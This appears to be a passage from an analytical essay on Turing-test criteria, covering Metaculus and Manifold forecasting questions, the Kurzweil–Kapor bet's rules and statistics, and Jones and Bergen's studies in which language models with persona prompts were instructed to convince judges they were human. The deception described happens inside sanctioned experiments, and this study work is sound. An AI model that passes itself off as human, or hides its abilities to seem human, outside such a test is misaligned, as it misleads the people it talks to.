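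### Counting the votes

The AI passes if at least half of the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of the confederates. With five confederates, 20% is one person, so at least half of the judges must rate the AI as more human than at least one of them. Metaculus gives this case as an example, in which each judge names one suspected impostor and the AI passes if at least half of the judges name a human.

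Suppose the AI is indistinguishable from the confederates, so that each judge in effect ranks the six at random. It avoids last place with any one judge 5/6 of the time. If there are four judges and they decide independently, its chance of avoiding last place with at least two of them is

1 − (1/6)⁴ − 4(5/6)(1/6)³ = 1275/1296,

or about 98%. In practice, judges who question the same six parties will tend to agree. If they agreed completely, four judges would be no better than one, and the AI's chance would be 5/6, or 83%. The real figure probably lies between the two.

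The number of confederates changes the result considerably, as the following figures for an indistinguishable AI show.

| Confederates | Number the AI must outrank | Chance with one judge | Chance with four independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 69% |
| 2 | 1 | 67% | 89% |
| 5 | 1 | 83% | 98% |
| 6 | 2 | 71% | 93% |
| 10 | 2 | 82% | 98% |

With six confederates instead of five, the AI must outrank two people instead of one, because 20% of six is 1.2. This makes the test harder, so an organiser who wanted the AI to pass would choose five.

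With one confederate, the rule reduces to a win rate of 50%, the same as Loebner's silver standard. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* argues that this is also the best score a machine should get, since by the logic of the test it cannot be more human than a human. A perfect imitation's expected score would therefore equal the pass mark, and it would pass only 54% of the time even with 100 independent judges. With five confederates and 100 judges, it would almost certainly pass.

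Some common ways of recording verdicts do not fit the rule. If judges label each party "human" or "machine", an AI that everyone labels human ties with every confederate who also gets that label. It has not been rated *more* human than any of them, so on a strict reading it fails. Asking each judge to name the one party they most suspect of being a machine avoids this problem if only one AI takes part. If there are two, a judge might name the weaker one and still find the stronger one less human than all the people.

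The criterion is also hard to apply when each judge meets only one of many confederates. A judge who has met one of a hundred confederates cannot rate the AI above 20 of them. The sensible reading is that the 20% refers to the confederates that judge has met, which again makes the requirement a 50% win rate.

### The choice of 20%

A low percentage makes sense because people differ in how human they seem in conversation, and an AI within the ordinary range should not fail because some confederates are unusually convincing. If the AI had to outrank at least half of five confederates, meaning three of them, a real person in its place would succeed with any given judge only half the time. Under the 20% rule, a person would nearly always pass. The silver standard in the weak AGI question is much worse in this respect, since a person reaches it in only 69% of contests.

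Expressing the threshold as a percentage also protects somewhat against an odd or unlucky confederate, but only in larger trials. With ten confederates, the AI must outrank two, so it cannot pass just because one person seems strange to everybody. With five or fewer, it has to outrank only one. If half the judges had ranked someone like Clay last, the AI would have passed even if every judge had ranked it next to last. A trial with five confederates is also more likely than a trial with one to include someone who makes a poor impression.

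An AI can also pass under this rule even if judges often identify it. In a test with 100 judges and five confederates, suppose 50 judges correctly name the AI as the impostor and the other 50 split evenly among the confederates, giving each ten votes. Judges who guessed at random would name the AI about 17 times and almost never 50 times. The AI still passes, though it would fail if one more judge identified it.

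Both of these AI systems would fail under a statistical rule of the kind considered for the general AI question. Whether Barnett's rule is too generous depends on what "pass" should mean. The rule is reasonable if the aim is to find an AI that people often mistake for a human under hard questioning, but passing does not show that the AI is indistinguishable from a human.

Samotsvety kept the requirement of half the judges but raised the share of confederates the AI must outrank from 20% to a third. With five confederates, the AI would have to outrank two instead of one. With four independent judges, this would lower an indistinguishable AI's chance of passing from 98% to 89%. With three confederates or fewer, the change makes no difference, because one person is already at least a third of the group.

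The 1991 contest shows how well a poor program could do under the 20% rule with lay judges. Each of the ten judges ranked six programs and two human confederates from least to most human. The winning program often repeated the judge's own words with the pronouns changed. By the organiser's count, at least three judges ranked it above one or both confederates. Barnett's rule would have required five. But the judges had only about seven minutes with each party and could not use trick questions. Shieber reports that computer experts could readily tell the programs from the people. A lenient count of votes would therefore matter much less if the judges were experts and had two hours.

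### Who counts as an expert

Metaculus unfortunately doesn't define "expert-level understanding", even though so much depends on the participants. A researcher who designs chips for AI has some expert knowledge but may rarely talk to a chatbot. Someone whose job is to try to make chatbots misbehave may have no degree in the subject but would probably be a better judge. A commenter on the Manifold market took a high-quality test to mean one with AI experts as judges and people with science or engineering doctorates as confederates. A doctorate in chemistry alone would not satisfy Barnett's definition, which requires confederates to know how AI fails.

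In their guidance on the weak AGI question, the administrators interpret its Loebner clause as requiring judges who are reasonably well informed about the field. "Expert-level" presumably sets a higher standard, but forecasters do not know how much higher.

Organisers could instead select judges by measuring their skill rather than by debating their qualifications. A paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* proposes a two-phase experiment that first identifies the people who are best at telling machines from humans, then uses them to judge the machines under test. But people who were good at spotting older chatbots may not be good at spotting a new one, and Barnett's definition requires knowledge of how *contemporary* systems fail. *the diligent turing test*, a post on LessWrong, recommends judges who are very familiar with AI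 and suggests that they research the subject before the trial or use feedback to improve. Organisers could combine the two proposals by training candidates on the latest public models and then keeping the best.

If the model is unreleased, the people who know its weaknesses best probably work for the company that built it, and they may have a financial or reputational stake in its success. Outside experts have less to gain from a pass but will know only how similar models fail. They would still qualify, because the definition requires knowledge of contemporary AI in general, and they would be the safer choice. However, they could spend much of their two hours trying weaknesses that the developers had already fixed.

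Metaculus sets no minimum number of judges either. Suppose each judge in a trial with five confederates correctly names the AI as the impostor 60% of the time. The AI would pass 40% of trials with one judge, 52% with four independent judges, because it needs to fool only two of them, and about 3% with 100 judges. Here too, an organiser would do well to ask the administrators in advance what panel size they would accept.

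### Settling the question

The question resolves on the date when someone first publishes a credible document indicating that an AI has passed, not on the date of the trial. Unlike the weak AGI question, it does not accept a developer's statement that their system *could* pass, so someone has to hold the test. It also drops the word "reliably", so one success is enough, however many trials failed before it.

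As with the general AI question, Metaculus's administrators must approve the test, and they say they will try to exclude tests with cheating, conflicts of interest or rogue participants. Their wording applies to whole tests, so one dishonest participant could invalidate a trial. With five confederates, the AI might pass because half the judges put the same confederate last. The administrators would then have to decide whether that person had sabotaged the test or merely come across badly. They would need the transcripts, and perhaps an explanation from the judges, but the criteria do not require the organiser to publish either.

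Nobody in particular has to organise the test, and it would take a lot of experts' time if every judge spent two hours with every party. Four judges with six parties each would spend 48 hours asking questions, and the five confederates would spend 40 hours answering them. A single two-hour group chat would reduce the total from 88 hours to 18, but the AI could then copy the confederates' manner, and the judges would hear one another's suspicions, so their verdicts would no longer be independent.

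Traders on Manifold, whose market refers to Barnett's question for possible criteria, also discussed the lack of an organiser. One asked whether any committee was planning a test, and another answered that there probably was none and that making such a deceptive AI might be neither easy nor wise. A third thought no one would ever train an AI to lie well enough to pass. That objection may be too strong, because the AI only has to follow an instruction to pretend, and a model that can play characters in fiction may need no special training in deception. The lack of a planned test is the more serious obstacle, because the question can't resolve without one.

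### Giveaways that may not matter

Another objection is that the test measures the wrong thing. Nuño Sempere, a member of Samotsvety, wrote *There will always be a Voigt-Kampff test* while forecasting on the group's version of the definition. The title refers to the procedure for detecting androids in the film *Blade Runner*. Sempere (2023) points out that a language model might give itself away through bland prose, favourite phrases or ignorance of recent news. It might also misunderstand certain jokes, or know too little about things people seldom discuss, such as shame and private fears. These weaknesses could persist for a long time in a system with a great effect on the economy. For example, Sempere had used the image generator DALL-E 2 to change the clothes in a photograph of himself, and he liked the result enough to use it on his social media profiles. The program had difficulty drawing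 teeth, but this did not make the picture less useful to him.

This objection is especially strong against an informed test. The calculations above assumed that judges decide independently, but experts are likely to know the same weaknesses. If one reliable giveaway remains, nearly all of them may find it, and the AI would then fail even though the rule allows it to fail with half of the judges. Two hours also give the judges time to check for many such weaknesses. The test could therefore place the arrival of AGI years after AI systems had begun to do most of the work that people care about.

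Barnett could reply that his question is about human-level ability, not economic impact, and that some of these weaknesses are real gaps in ability. A system that cannot follow a new joke, or produce an original idea when a judge asks for one, lacks an ability that most people have. A favourite phrase or a refusal to swear is much weaker evidence of such a gap, but either could decide the judge's verdict.

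Samotsvety (2023) acknowledged that judges might still be able to identify an AI long after it had become very capable and valuable. The group therefore told its forecasters to interpret the definition "in spirit" and not to worry about edge cases. That works for forecasters who only want to estimate a date, but Metaculus's administrators have less freedom because they cannot resolve the question until someone reports that an AI has passed.

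## The Kurzweil–Kapor bet and the markets built on it

In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, an American software entrepreneur, predicted that no machine would pass a Turing test by 2029, and the inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil bet that one would. The wager uses a demanding version of the test and was the first on Long Bets, a site run by the Long Now Foundation, a non-profit that encourages long-term thinking. The foundation administers the bet.

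The site's entry, Kapor's *Bet 1* (2002), gives the stake as $20,000. If Kapor wins, the money will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group he co-founded. If Kurzweil wins, it will go to the Kurzweil Foundation. Wired explained in May 2002 that Long Bets treats all stakes as charitable donations.

### The two arguments

In *Why I Think I Will Win*, Kapor (2002) argued that judges could identify a machine by its lack of human experience. He thought that people learn mostly by living in a body among other people, and that they never write most of this knowledge down. Kurzweil expected a machine to educate itself by reading, but Kapor thought that reading a whole library would produce only a kind of idiot savant. A smart judge could soon expose it by asking how things feel, smell or taste. Kapor could imagine a machine getting a perfect SAT score, because he thought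 the exam depended on recalling facts. He also distrusted AI researchers' forecasts because of what had happened with expert systems, programs meant to match specialists in many fields. Investors had put large sums into them in the 1980s, but they worked only in narrow fields.

Kurzweil estimated that the brain has 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, and that each connection performs 200 operations a second, for a total of 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. He expected ordinary silicon chips to reach that speed before 2020. He admitted that the software would be harder. He planned to copy the brain's methods with the help of scanners the size of blood cells, which he expected to be traveling through the capillaries within 20 to 25 years. He agreed with Kapor that responding well to emotion is the most complex thing people do, but he considered it a capability of the brain like any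 other, so a machine that worked like a brain would have it too. He thought a simulated body would make up for the machine's lack of a real one.

Both men were partly wrong about how machines would learn to converse. Today's language models learn mainly from text, without the brain scanning Kurzweil expected. Their fluency on subjects like food and grief also suggests that people write down more of their experience than Kapor supposed. Kapor's prediction could still come true, since it concerns a determined judge, who may find the models' gaps. Kapor ended his essay by calling Kurzweil smarter than any machine was going to be. In *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"* (Kurzweil, 2002), Kurzweil thanked him for the compliment and said he wished it were true.

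### The committee and the people it chooses

KurzweilAI's *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out the rules, which Kurzweil prepared in consultation with Kapor. A committee of three runs the test. Kurzweil and Kapor each take a seat or name someone to fill it, and the two of them choose the third member. If they can't agree, Long Now appoints someone it considers qualified to represent a "middle ground" position. Because the bet lasts 27 years, either man could become unavailable, in which case Long Now must try to find a replacement who shares his views.

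The committee then appoints three judges and three "human foils", the rules' term for confederates. The judges must not know the confederates personally or by reputation, which prevents them from relying on shared experiences. The rule would also make it awkward to use well-known AI researchers as confederates.

Everyone involved, including the committee, must be human as people understood the word in 2001. That excludes anyone with a brain implant that enhances intelligence, or with genetic enhancements beyond what existed in 2001. The machine may simulate neurons but may not contain living ones. The rules also exclude people whose intelligence is enhanced by a computer outside the body. Read literally, this might exclude anyone with a smartphone, but Kurzweil and Kapor presumably meant that nobody may get help from a computer during the test. On that reading, neither a judge nor a confederate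 could consult a chatbot. Metaculus's general AI question has no rule about this.

The bettors set no standard for the judges' expertise. The committee only has to use its "best judgment", and it also writes the judges' instructions, including any instruction to try hard to expose the machine. Kapor's representative would want expert judges. Kurzweil's would have less reason to, but Kurzweil wrote that the test demands human-level intelligence only if the judge is competent, so his side would find it hard to argue for three naive judges.

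### Twenty-four hours of interviews

In each trial, every judge interviews the machine and all three confederates for two hours each, which comes to eight hours per judge and 24 hours in total. A long series of five-minute chats therefore wouldn't meet the requirement, though it technically could under Barnett's definition of a "long" test.

The interviews consist of text messages, like an instant-messaging chat in 2001, so judges cannot ask for a photograph or a recording, but they can ask about anything else. The confederates are told to respond in as human a way as possible. All four candidates may invent their life stories, so a judge who catches one in a lie has not proved that it is a machine. Kurzweil thought the machine would still have the harder task, because a confederate can simply describe a real life, while the machine has to make one up and keep it consistent for two hours.

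One session contains at least three trials, so it involves at least 72 hours of interviews. It is unclear whether the committee must find new people for each trial, but it probably should, because judges who met the same confederates again would recognise them and could identify the machine by elimination.

Kurzweil, his representative, any other committee member or Long Now may call an early session at any time before the final one in 2029. Whoever calls it selects or provides the machine, and a company cannot enter a model on its own. If Kurzweil or another committee member calls an early session, they must pay for it or raise the money. Long Now may refuse to hold more than two early sessions if it finds them too much work.

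An early session can only help Kurzweil. He wins at once if a machine passes before the end of 2029, and if it fails he can try again with a better one. Kapor wins if no machine has passed by then, even if nobody provided one capable of passing.

### Two conditions for a pass

At the end of a trial, each judge labels every candidate "human" or "machine" and ranks all four from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). To pass, the machine must meet two conditions:

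- **Verdict condition:** at least two of the three judges label the machine human.
- **Ranking condition:** the machine's median rank is equal to or higher than the median rank of at least two of the three confederates.

The median is the middle of the three judges' ranks. Suppose the confederates are Anna, Ben and Carl, and the judges vote as follows.

| | Label for the machine | Machine's rank | Anna's rank | Ben's rank | Carl's rank |
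|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Human | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Judge 2 | Human | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Judge 3 | Machine | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Median | | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Two of the three judges labelled the machine human, so it meets the verdict condition. It still fails the test, because its median rank of 2 is higher than only Carl's, and it needed to equal or beat the median ranks of two confederates. The same votes would be a pass under Barnett's 20% rule, because two of the three judges found the machine more human than one of the three confederates.

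The opposite result requires suspicious judges. Suppose two judges each label everyone except Anna a machine, and both rank Anna first, followed by the machine, Ben and Carl. The machine's median rank is then 3, above Ben's and Carl's, so it meets the ranking condition, but it fails the verdict condition because two judges labelled it a machine. Overcautious judges of the kind Turing worried about could therefore win the bet for Kapor.

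The verdict condition can change the result only if judges label more than one candidate a machine. Suppose each judge labels only the candidate ranked last. A machine that fails the verdict condition has then been ranked last by at least two judges, so its median rank is 1. No confederate can also have a median of 1, because that would take two last places and at most one is left. The machine therefore fails the ranking condition too.

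### How many trials it must pass

Suppose again that a machine is indistinguishable from people, so that each judge ranks the four candidates at random. If we sort the candidates by median rank, the top two always meet the ranking condition. The candidate in third place also meets it if its median equals the one just above it, which happens 2/9 of the time. The candidate in last place meets it only if the three lowest medians are all equal, which happens 1/36 of the time. By symmetry, the machine's chance is

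(2 + 2/9 + 1/36) / 4 = 9/16,

or about 56%. If the judges label only their last-ranked candidate a machine, this is also its chance of passing the whole trial. Barnett's rule would give the same machine an 84% chance with the same three judges and three confederates, so the bet is considerably stricter.

But a session has at least three trials, and the bettors did not specify how many the machine must pass. The table shows how much this matters. The right-hand column is for a weaker machine, which each judge ranks last 60% of the time and otherwise ranks first, second or third with equal probability. This gives it about a 21% chance of passing a single trial. Both columns assume that the judges decide independently.

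| Trials it must pass | Indistinguishable machine | Weaker machine |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of three | 92% | 50% |
| At least two of three | 59% | 11% |
| All three | 18% | 1% |

The rules, read literally, require only one successful trial, because they define a pass by the votes of three judges and Kurzweil wins if a computer passes. But the extra trials would then only give the machine more chances, and a machine that judges usually identify would win the bet half the time. Requiring success in all three trials would be too strict, since even a real person in the machine's place would fail about 82% of the time. Requiring two of three is a reasonable compromise, although a machine indistinguishable from a person would still lose 41% of the time.

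The committee could reduce the role of luck by holding more trials, because three is only a minimum. It has less freedom to change the pass conditions. Kurzweil and Kapor may amend the general rules by agreement, or the committee may do so if either is unavailable, but only if a rule is inconsistent, unfair, infeasible or contrary to Turing's intention. The rules do not seem to specify how many trials are needed to pass, so the committee can set that number in its detailed procedures. It would be wise to do so before anyone has seen a vote.

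### Claims of an early pass

Kurzweil predicted in *The Singularity Is Near* that people would claim too early that a machine had passed the Turing test, and that knowledgeable observers, probably including himself, would debunk those claims. He thought that by the time most people agreed a machine had passed, machines would have been able to do so for a long while.

The first famous claim that a program had passed the Turing test came in June 2014, when the University of Reading announced that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had done so after five-minute conversations. The Daily Dot asked whether Kapor now owed Kurzweil $20,000, and people around the world wrote to congratulate Kurzweil. He declined the victory within days, as Business Insider reported in *Ray Kurzweil Says He Didn't Actually Win The Longest-Running Bet* (2014).

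Kurzweil gave three reasons. First, Goostman posed as a 13-year-old who spoke English as a second language, which Kurzweil considered effectively a restriction on the conversation because it excused ignorance and odd grammar. Second, five minutes was so short that naive judges were likely to be fooled. Third, Kurzweil had chatted with the program and found it unimpressive. It could not add two marbles to two marbles when he put the question in words, and it later gave nearly the same evasive answer to another question about marbles. It also kept asking where he lived after he had told it.

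Kapor agreed that the bet was still open. When Long Now asked on Twitter whether the result was rigorous enough to settle it, he answered "Not at all", according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014).

The official test lets candidates invent a history, so the persona would not have disqualified Goostman. But Goostman would have had to sustain the character for two hours with each judge, and its repetition would have become obvious. The verdict condition, which requires fooling at least two of three judges, is also stricter than the 30% threshold that Reading used. If each judge had a one in three chance of taking Goostman for a human, it would have met the condition only 26% of the time.

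In March 2025, a podcast host asked Kurzweil about the bet. According to TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 810 transcript* (2025), which is machine-generated and may not give his exact words, he noted that some people thought language models could already pass. He had expected about five years in which people would make such claims and others would doubt them, and he believed this period had begun. He predicted that by 2029 everyone would accept that machines had passed. That prediction is about public opinion, whereas the bet depends on the labels and rankings given by three judges.

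He also agreed with the host that a machine would have to "dumb itself down", because a person could not do four days' work in 40 seconds. This is relevant to a dispute among Manifold traders. One recalled a suggestion that Kapor would violate the spirit of the bet if he claimed victory because the machine had revealed itself by being too clever. The trader disagreed because Kapor's essay is about how hard it is to imitate a person. Kurzweil's remark suggests that he sees the test the same way.

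In May 2026, La Nación's *Es científico, trabajó en Google y predice que en 2029 los humanos* reported that Kurzweil still predicted the Turing test would be passed in 2029 and thought that date might be conservative. The article does not mention the bet. Neither Kapor nor Long Now seems to have commented publicly on the bet in 2025 or 2026, or to have announced a committee or a date for the final session.

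### Markets that follow the official test

In May 2020, Barnett opened Metaculus question 3648 on whether an AI will complete the bet's test before 2030. It closes on 31 December 2029, the last day Kurzweil can win. Its 525 forecasters gave an 85% chance that an AI would complete the test in time.

Traders on Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* put Kurzweil's chance at 60%. The market resolves to "yes" only if Long Now announces that Kurzweil has won, and to "no" if Long Now names Kapor as the winner. According to a later clarification, Long Now will arrange the test, and no other Turing test will count.

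The two questions will normally have the same answer, but they could resolve differently if one side conceded the bet, which its rules do not mention. Suppose Kapor decided in 2028 that machines were obviously good enough and conceded without a test. If Long Now accepted this and declared Kurzweil the winner, the Manifold market would resolve to "yes". Judging by its title, the Metaculus question would resolve to "no", because no AI would have completed the test. A trader on another Manifold market thought a concession was the most likely way for any of these questions to resolve, and expected chaos on the prediction markets if it happened.

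The Manifold market's resolution criteria also don't cover what happens if Long Now never announces a winner, for instance because the committee cannot agree on whether a trial was valid. This is less likely because the bet's rules require the committee to devise a procedure for resolving deadlocks.

### Any similarly good test

Manifold runs *AGI When? [High Quality Turing Test]* to supply the date on the "Big Clock" on its AI page. The market resolves to the year in which an AI exists that is *capable* of passing a high-quality adversarial Turing test, and no particular organiser has to run the test. The bet and Barnett's question provide proposed criteria, but the market covers "any similarly high-quality test". Manifold describes the criteria as a draft that it may update to fit the spirit of the question.

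*AGI When?* names no organiser, so its answer does not depend on one foundation and one committee. Suppose a university held an excellent test in 2028, with fifty expert judges and three-hour interviews, and a machine passed easily. If nobody provided that machine for Long Now's final session a year later, Kapor would win the bet, and both markets on it would presumably resolve in his favour. *AGI When?* could still resolve to 2028, which seems the better answer to a question about what AI can do.

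The drawback is that somebody at Manifold has to decide whether a test was good enough. In the bet, each side has a representative who can object to a weak panel or an unfair procedure before the test begins. For the market, a university might choose its judges and pass rule without any sceptic in the room, and traders would argue about those choices afterwards, when they already knew which answer would pay. Some of these arguments have no obvious way to be settled, because Manifold's two suggested sources disagree. For example, with the votes for Anna, Ben, Carl and the machine in the table above, the machine passes under Barnett's rule but fails under the bet's.

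In 2025, some traders discussed a five-minute test in which judges picked a language model as the human 73% of the time. One bought shares, taking the result as strong evidence that a machine could already pass a full test or soon would, but acknowledged that the criteria require at least two hours. Another, who had taken part in the experiment online, thought the participants were poor judges and said it was certainly not a high-quality test. Manifold did not resolve the market. That decision was easy because the test was so short, but a well-run 90-minute test would be much harder to rule on.

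A mediocre machine would also become more likely to pass somewhere. If ten universities each held one trial under the bet's pass conditions, the weaker machine described above would have a 90% chance of passing at least one. Manifold could guard against this by also counting failures. The word "capable" gives it grounds to do so, since one success in ten trials is poor evidence of a capability. But organisers might publicise only the successes.

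If nobody holds a test by the end of 2029, Kapor wins the bet, but *AGI When?* stays open. Its possible answers run up to 2049, which traders understand to mean 2049 or later. The market may also resolve to a year before the test. If a machine released in 2030 passed a test held in 2032, the market's wording suggests it would resolve to 2030, whereas Barnett's question would resolve to the date when someone published the result.

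## Short Turing tests that language models passed, 2024 to 2026

The five-minute test that Manifold traders argued about in 2025 followed two years of similar experiments. Most of the early ones were two-party tests, which are easier to organise than three-party tests but harder to interpret.

### Two-party tests of GPT-4

*Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023) describes an online guessing game that more than 1.5 million people played in its first month. Players chatted for two minutes with a stranger or a bot, in messages of at most 100 characters, and then guessed which. They guessed correctly in 73% of games with humans and mistook the bot for a human in 40% of games with bots. Persona prompts gave the bots names, jobs and quirks, and some bots made spelling mistakes or left the chat when offended. Human players could behave as they liked, and many pretended to be bots, which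 probably made real people harder to recognise.

Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, gave volunteer judges up to five minutes to question one hidden party. OpenAI's GPT-4 convinced judges it was human in 6% of games with the worst prompt and 49.7% with the best, while human confederates convinced them in 66%. Jones and Bergen called the result ambiguous. GPT-4's best score was about what guessing would produce but well below the human score, and they had not committed in advance to either comparison. Some confederates had also pretended to be machines for fun.

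For their next experiment, reported in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), Jones and Bergen recruited 500 participants through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. This time they published their rule for passing beforehand. GPT-4 would pass if judges did no better than chance at detecting it but better than chance at detecting the 1960s chatbot ELIZA. GPT-4 passed. Judges took it for a human in 54% of games, compared with 22% for ELIZA and 67% for real people.

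GPT-4 passed even though people scored higher, because the rule compares a machine's score with chance rather than with people's scores. Jones and Bergen had argued in 2023 that a comparison with people may be unfair, since the machine has to deceive the judge and a person only has to be honest. The gap of 13 percentage points was unlikely to be an accident, though, so the judges had some ability to tell GPT-4 from people. A judge who was equally likely to meet GPT-4 or a person, and who answered as these judges did, would be right about GPT-4 46% of the time and about people 67% of the time, or 56.5% overall, which is poor but better than chance.

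Language models did much worse in early three-party tests. Jones and Bergen cite two, both with older models, in which judges identified the machine more than 90% of the time. Restrepo Echavarria (2025), in *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test*, concluded that ChatGPT-4 failed because judges found its intellectual abilities greater than an individual human's. Giunti (2025), in a reply also called *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test*, objected that this conclusion rested on rigid criteria and limited data. A model that fails in this way might do better if its prompt told it to hide what it knows, as Jones and Bergen's prompt for GPT-4 already had.

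### The three-party experiment

In March 2025, Jones and Bergen released a preprint, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, on two studies using three-party tests. They published an expanded version in the journal PNAS in May 2026. One study had 126 psychology undergraduates from the University of California, San Diego, who received course credit. The other had 158 people from Prolific, who received $13.75 for about 50 minutes. Nobody earned more for giving correct verdicts or convincing a judge.

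Each participant was due to play eight rounds, four as a judge and four as a confederate. The judge held two conversations on a split screen, one with a person and one with a machine, and wrote first in each. Players could send only one message at a time, of up to 300 characters, and could not paste text. After five minutes, or earlier if they felt ready, the judge picked the party they believed was human, rated their confidence and gave a reason.

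The 1,023 games that Jones and Bergen analysed had a median length of eight messages over 4.2 minutes. The later replication shows that this count refers to one conversation, so a typical judge asked each hidden party about four questions and read four answers. Typing took up much of the time. The machines also had to answer at a human pace, so the software delayed their messages by

1 second + 0.3 seconds per character of the reply + 0.03 seconds per character of the message before it,

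plus a short random pause. A 50-character reply to a 50-character question therefore arrived after about 18 seconds. Without the delay, judges could have spotted the machine by its speed alone.

The four AI systems were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and ELIZA. The basic prompt contained an instruction to convince the judge in a Turing test that the language model was human. It also included the instructions given to participants, recent news, and facts a real participant would know, such as the current psychology courses or the rate of pay. The persona prompt added an instruction to act as an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The study tested GPT-4.5 and LLaMa with both prompts, but GPT-4o with only the basic one.

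For the 2025 study, Jones and Bergen chose the persona prompt and the two main models in an earlier trial of five prompts and seven models, then tested the chosen combinations again with new judges. This was an improvement on the 2023 study, in which they tried dozens of combinations and reported the best score from the same games they had used to find it, because a score selected that way tends to be partly luck.

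Each judge was due to meet both GPT-4.5 and LLaMa playing the same slangy introvert, and might have recognised the character the second time. Jones and Bergen tested for this and found no significant improvement in accuracy in either group.

### Win rates

The table gives each machine's win rate.

| Machine | Prompt | Undergraduates | Online participants | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
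| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Basic | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Basic | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | None | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Basic | 17% | 25% | 21% |

GPT-4.5 and LLaMa each played about 250 games with the persona prompt. The other four rows rest on between 123 and 141 games each.

Every machine did worse against the undergraduates. Jones and Bergen suggest that students have more in common than strangers on the internet, so a student judge can ask about the latest slang or where to eat on campus. The undergraduates also seemed to judge better with all but one questioning strategy. Even so, in more than two thirds of games, student judges picked GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt as the human over a fellow student.

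The character was supposed to be 19, but it did better in the online group, whose mean age was 39, than among the undergraduates, whose mean age was 21. People of about 21 may be quicker to notice when somebody is imitating a 19-year-old.

Jones and Bergen report that GPT-4o passed as human in 77% of its games in a two-party test with a persona prompt, but its win rate in the three-party test was 21%, slightly below ELIZA's. Nobody gave GPT-4o the persona prompt in the three-party test, so it's unclear whether the difference came from the missing persona, the presence of a real person for comparison, or both.

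### How to show that judges can't tell

No experiment can prove that a win rate is exactly 50%, so researchers usually test whether it is *significantly* below 50%, meaning lower than judges would be likely to produce by guessing. If it isn't, they may conclude that the machine has passed. This rule, which was considered for the general AI question, is easiest to satisfy in a small test.

Wellyanto and colleagues' imitation game had too few rounds to establish whether judges could tell the system from the person it imitated. The system imitated one of the authors, and the author's friends and colleagues had to pick the real one. They did so in 13 of 20 rounds, which gives the system a win rate of 35%, not significantly different from chance. The researchers sensibly treat the result as no more than suggestive. If a machine's true win rate is 35%, a test with 20 games will miss the difference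 from chance about three times in four at the usual 5% significance level, while a test with 200 games would almost never miss it.

The experiment included ELIZA because inattentive judges can also produce a score near 50%. ELIZA scored significantly below chance in both groups, so the judges could detect at least one machine under the same conditions.

This control is useful but lenient. If judges guessed at random in some games against ELIZA and were always right in the others, its 23% win rate would mean that they guessed in 46% of the games. They probably guessed less often than that, because many who chose ELIZA gave a reason, such as that an AI would not be so rude or sarcastic. But success against a 1960s program doesn't show that the judges could detect subtler faults in a modern one.

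A win rate well above 50% is much stronger evidence than one near 50%. Guessing pushes every machine's score towards 50%, so it can raise a poor machine's score but cannot explain why judges chose a machine more often than a person. GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt won 185 of 254 games (73%). If judges had guessed in every game, the chance of them choosing it that often would have been less than one in a million. Its win rate was significantly above 50% in both groups, which makes it the clearest pass in the experiment.

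LLaMa's result is less clear. With the persona prompt, it won significantly more than half its games online but only 49 of 108 with undergraduate judges. If those 108 games were independent, its true win rate with such judges could plausibly be anywhere between 36% and 55%. The p-value is the probability that judges who were guessing would do at least this well. Jones and Bergen halved it, making the test harder to pass, because they were testing two models and either could have supported the claim that a machine had passed. This lowered LLaMa's p-value from 0.17 to 0.08, still above the usual limit of 0.05. LLaMa passed under the rule they had announced, but 108 games are too few to show that undergraduates cannot tell it from a person.

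Without the persona, both models won significantly fewer than 50% of their games with the undergraduates. Neither was significantly below 50% in the online group, although GPT-4.5 won only 42% of its 76 games there. That counts as a pass if a model fails only when its win rate is significantly below 50%, which again shows how little such a pass can mean.

### Fifteen minutes instead of five

Jones and Bergen ran a third study to address the possible objection that a conversation with four questions is too short to expose anything. This study appears in the PNAS article but not in the 2025 preprint. They recruited 205 people from Prolific for 396 games and did not let judges finish early, so every game lasted 15 minutes. The median conversation had 22 messages, or about 11 questions to each hidden party. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the study used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt.

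The article gives no confidence intervals for this study, but it lists the wins and losses. The intervals below are calculated from those counts on the assumption that the games are independent, which is only roughly true because most judges played more than one.

| Machine | Games | Win rate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with persona | 150 | 59% | 51–67% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 151 | 56% | 48–63% |
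| ELIZA | 95 | 17% | 11–26% |

Neither language model's win rate was significantly below 50%, so both passed again. GPT-5's was slightly above 50%, but the evidence that judges preferred it to people is much weaker than for GPT-4.5. After correction for testing two models, GPT-5's p-value was 0.05, the usual threshold for significance. LLaMa's win rate is consistent with it being exactly as convincing as the average confederate.

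The effect of the extra ten minutes is less clear. GPT-4.5 won 76% of its shorter games online and GPT-5 won 59% of its longer ones, but the change of model could explain the drop. LLaMa and ELIZA are better comparisons because they appeared in both studies with participants from the same website. LLaMa's win rate fell from 65% to 56% and ELIZA's from 27% to 17%. Each drop could easily be due to chance, but both are in the direction we would expect if longer questioning helps judges.

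In the five-minute games, judges who spent longer were also more accurate against LLaMa, but not significantly more accurate against all the machines together. Those judges chose when to stop, so the longer games may simply have had more careful judges. In the 15-minute study, where nobody could choose when to stop, the number of messages made no difference to accuracy.

Jones and Bergen conclude that time pressure does not explain the original results. That conclusion is fair for 15-minute games, since LLaMa still won more than half of the ones it played.

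### What the judges asked

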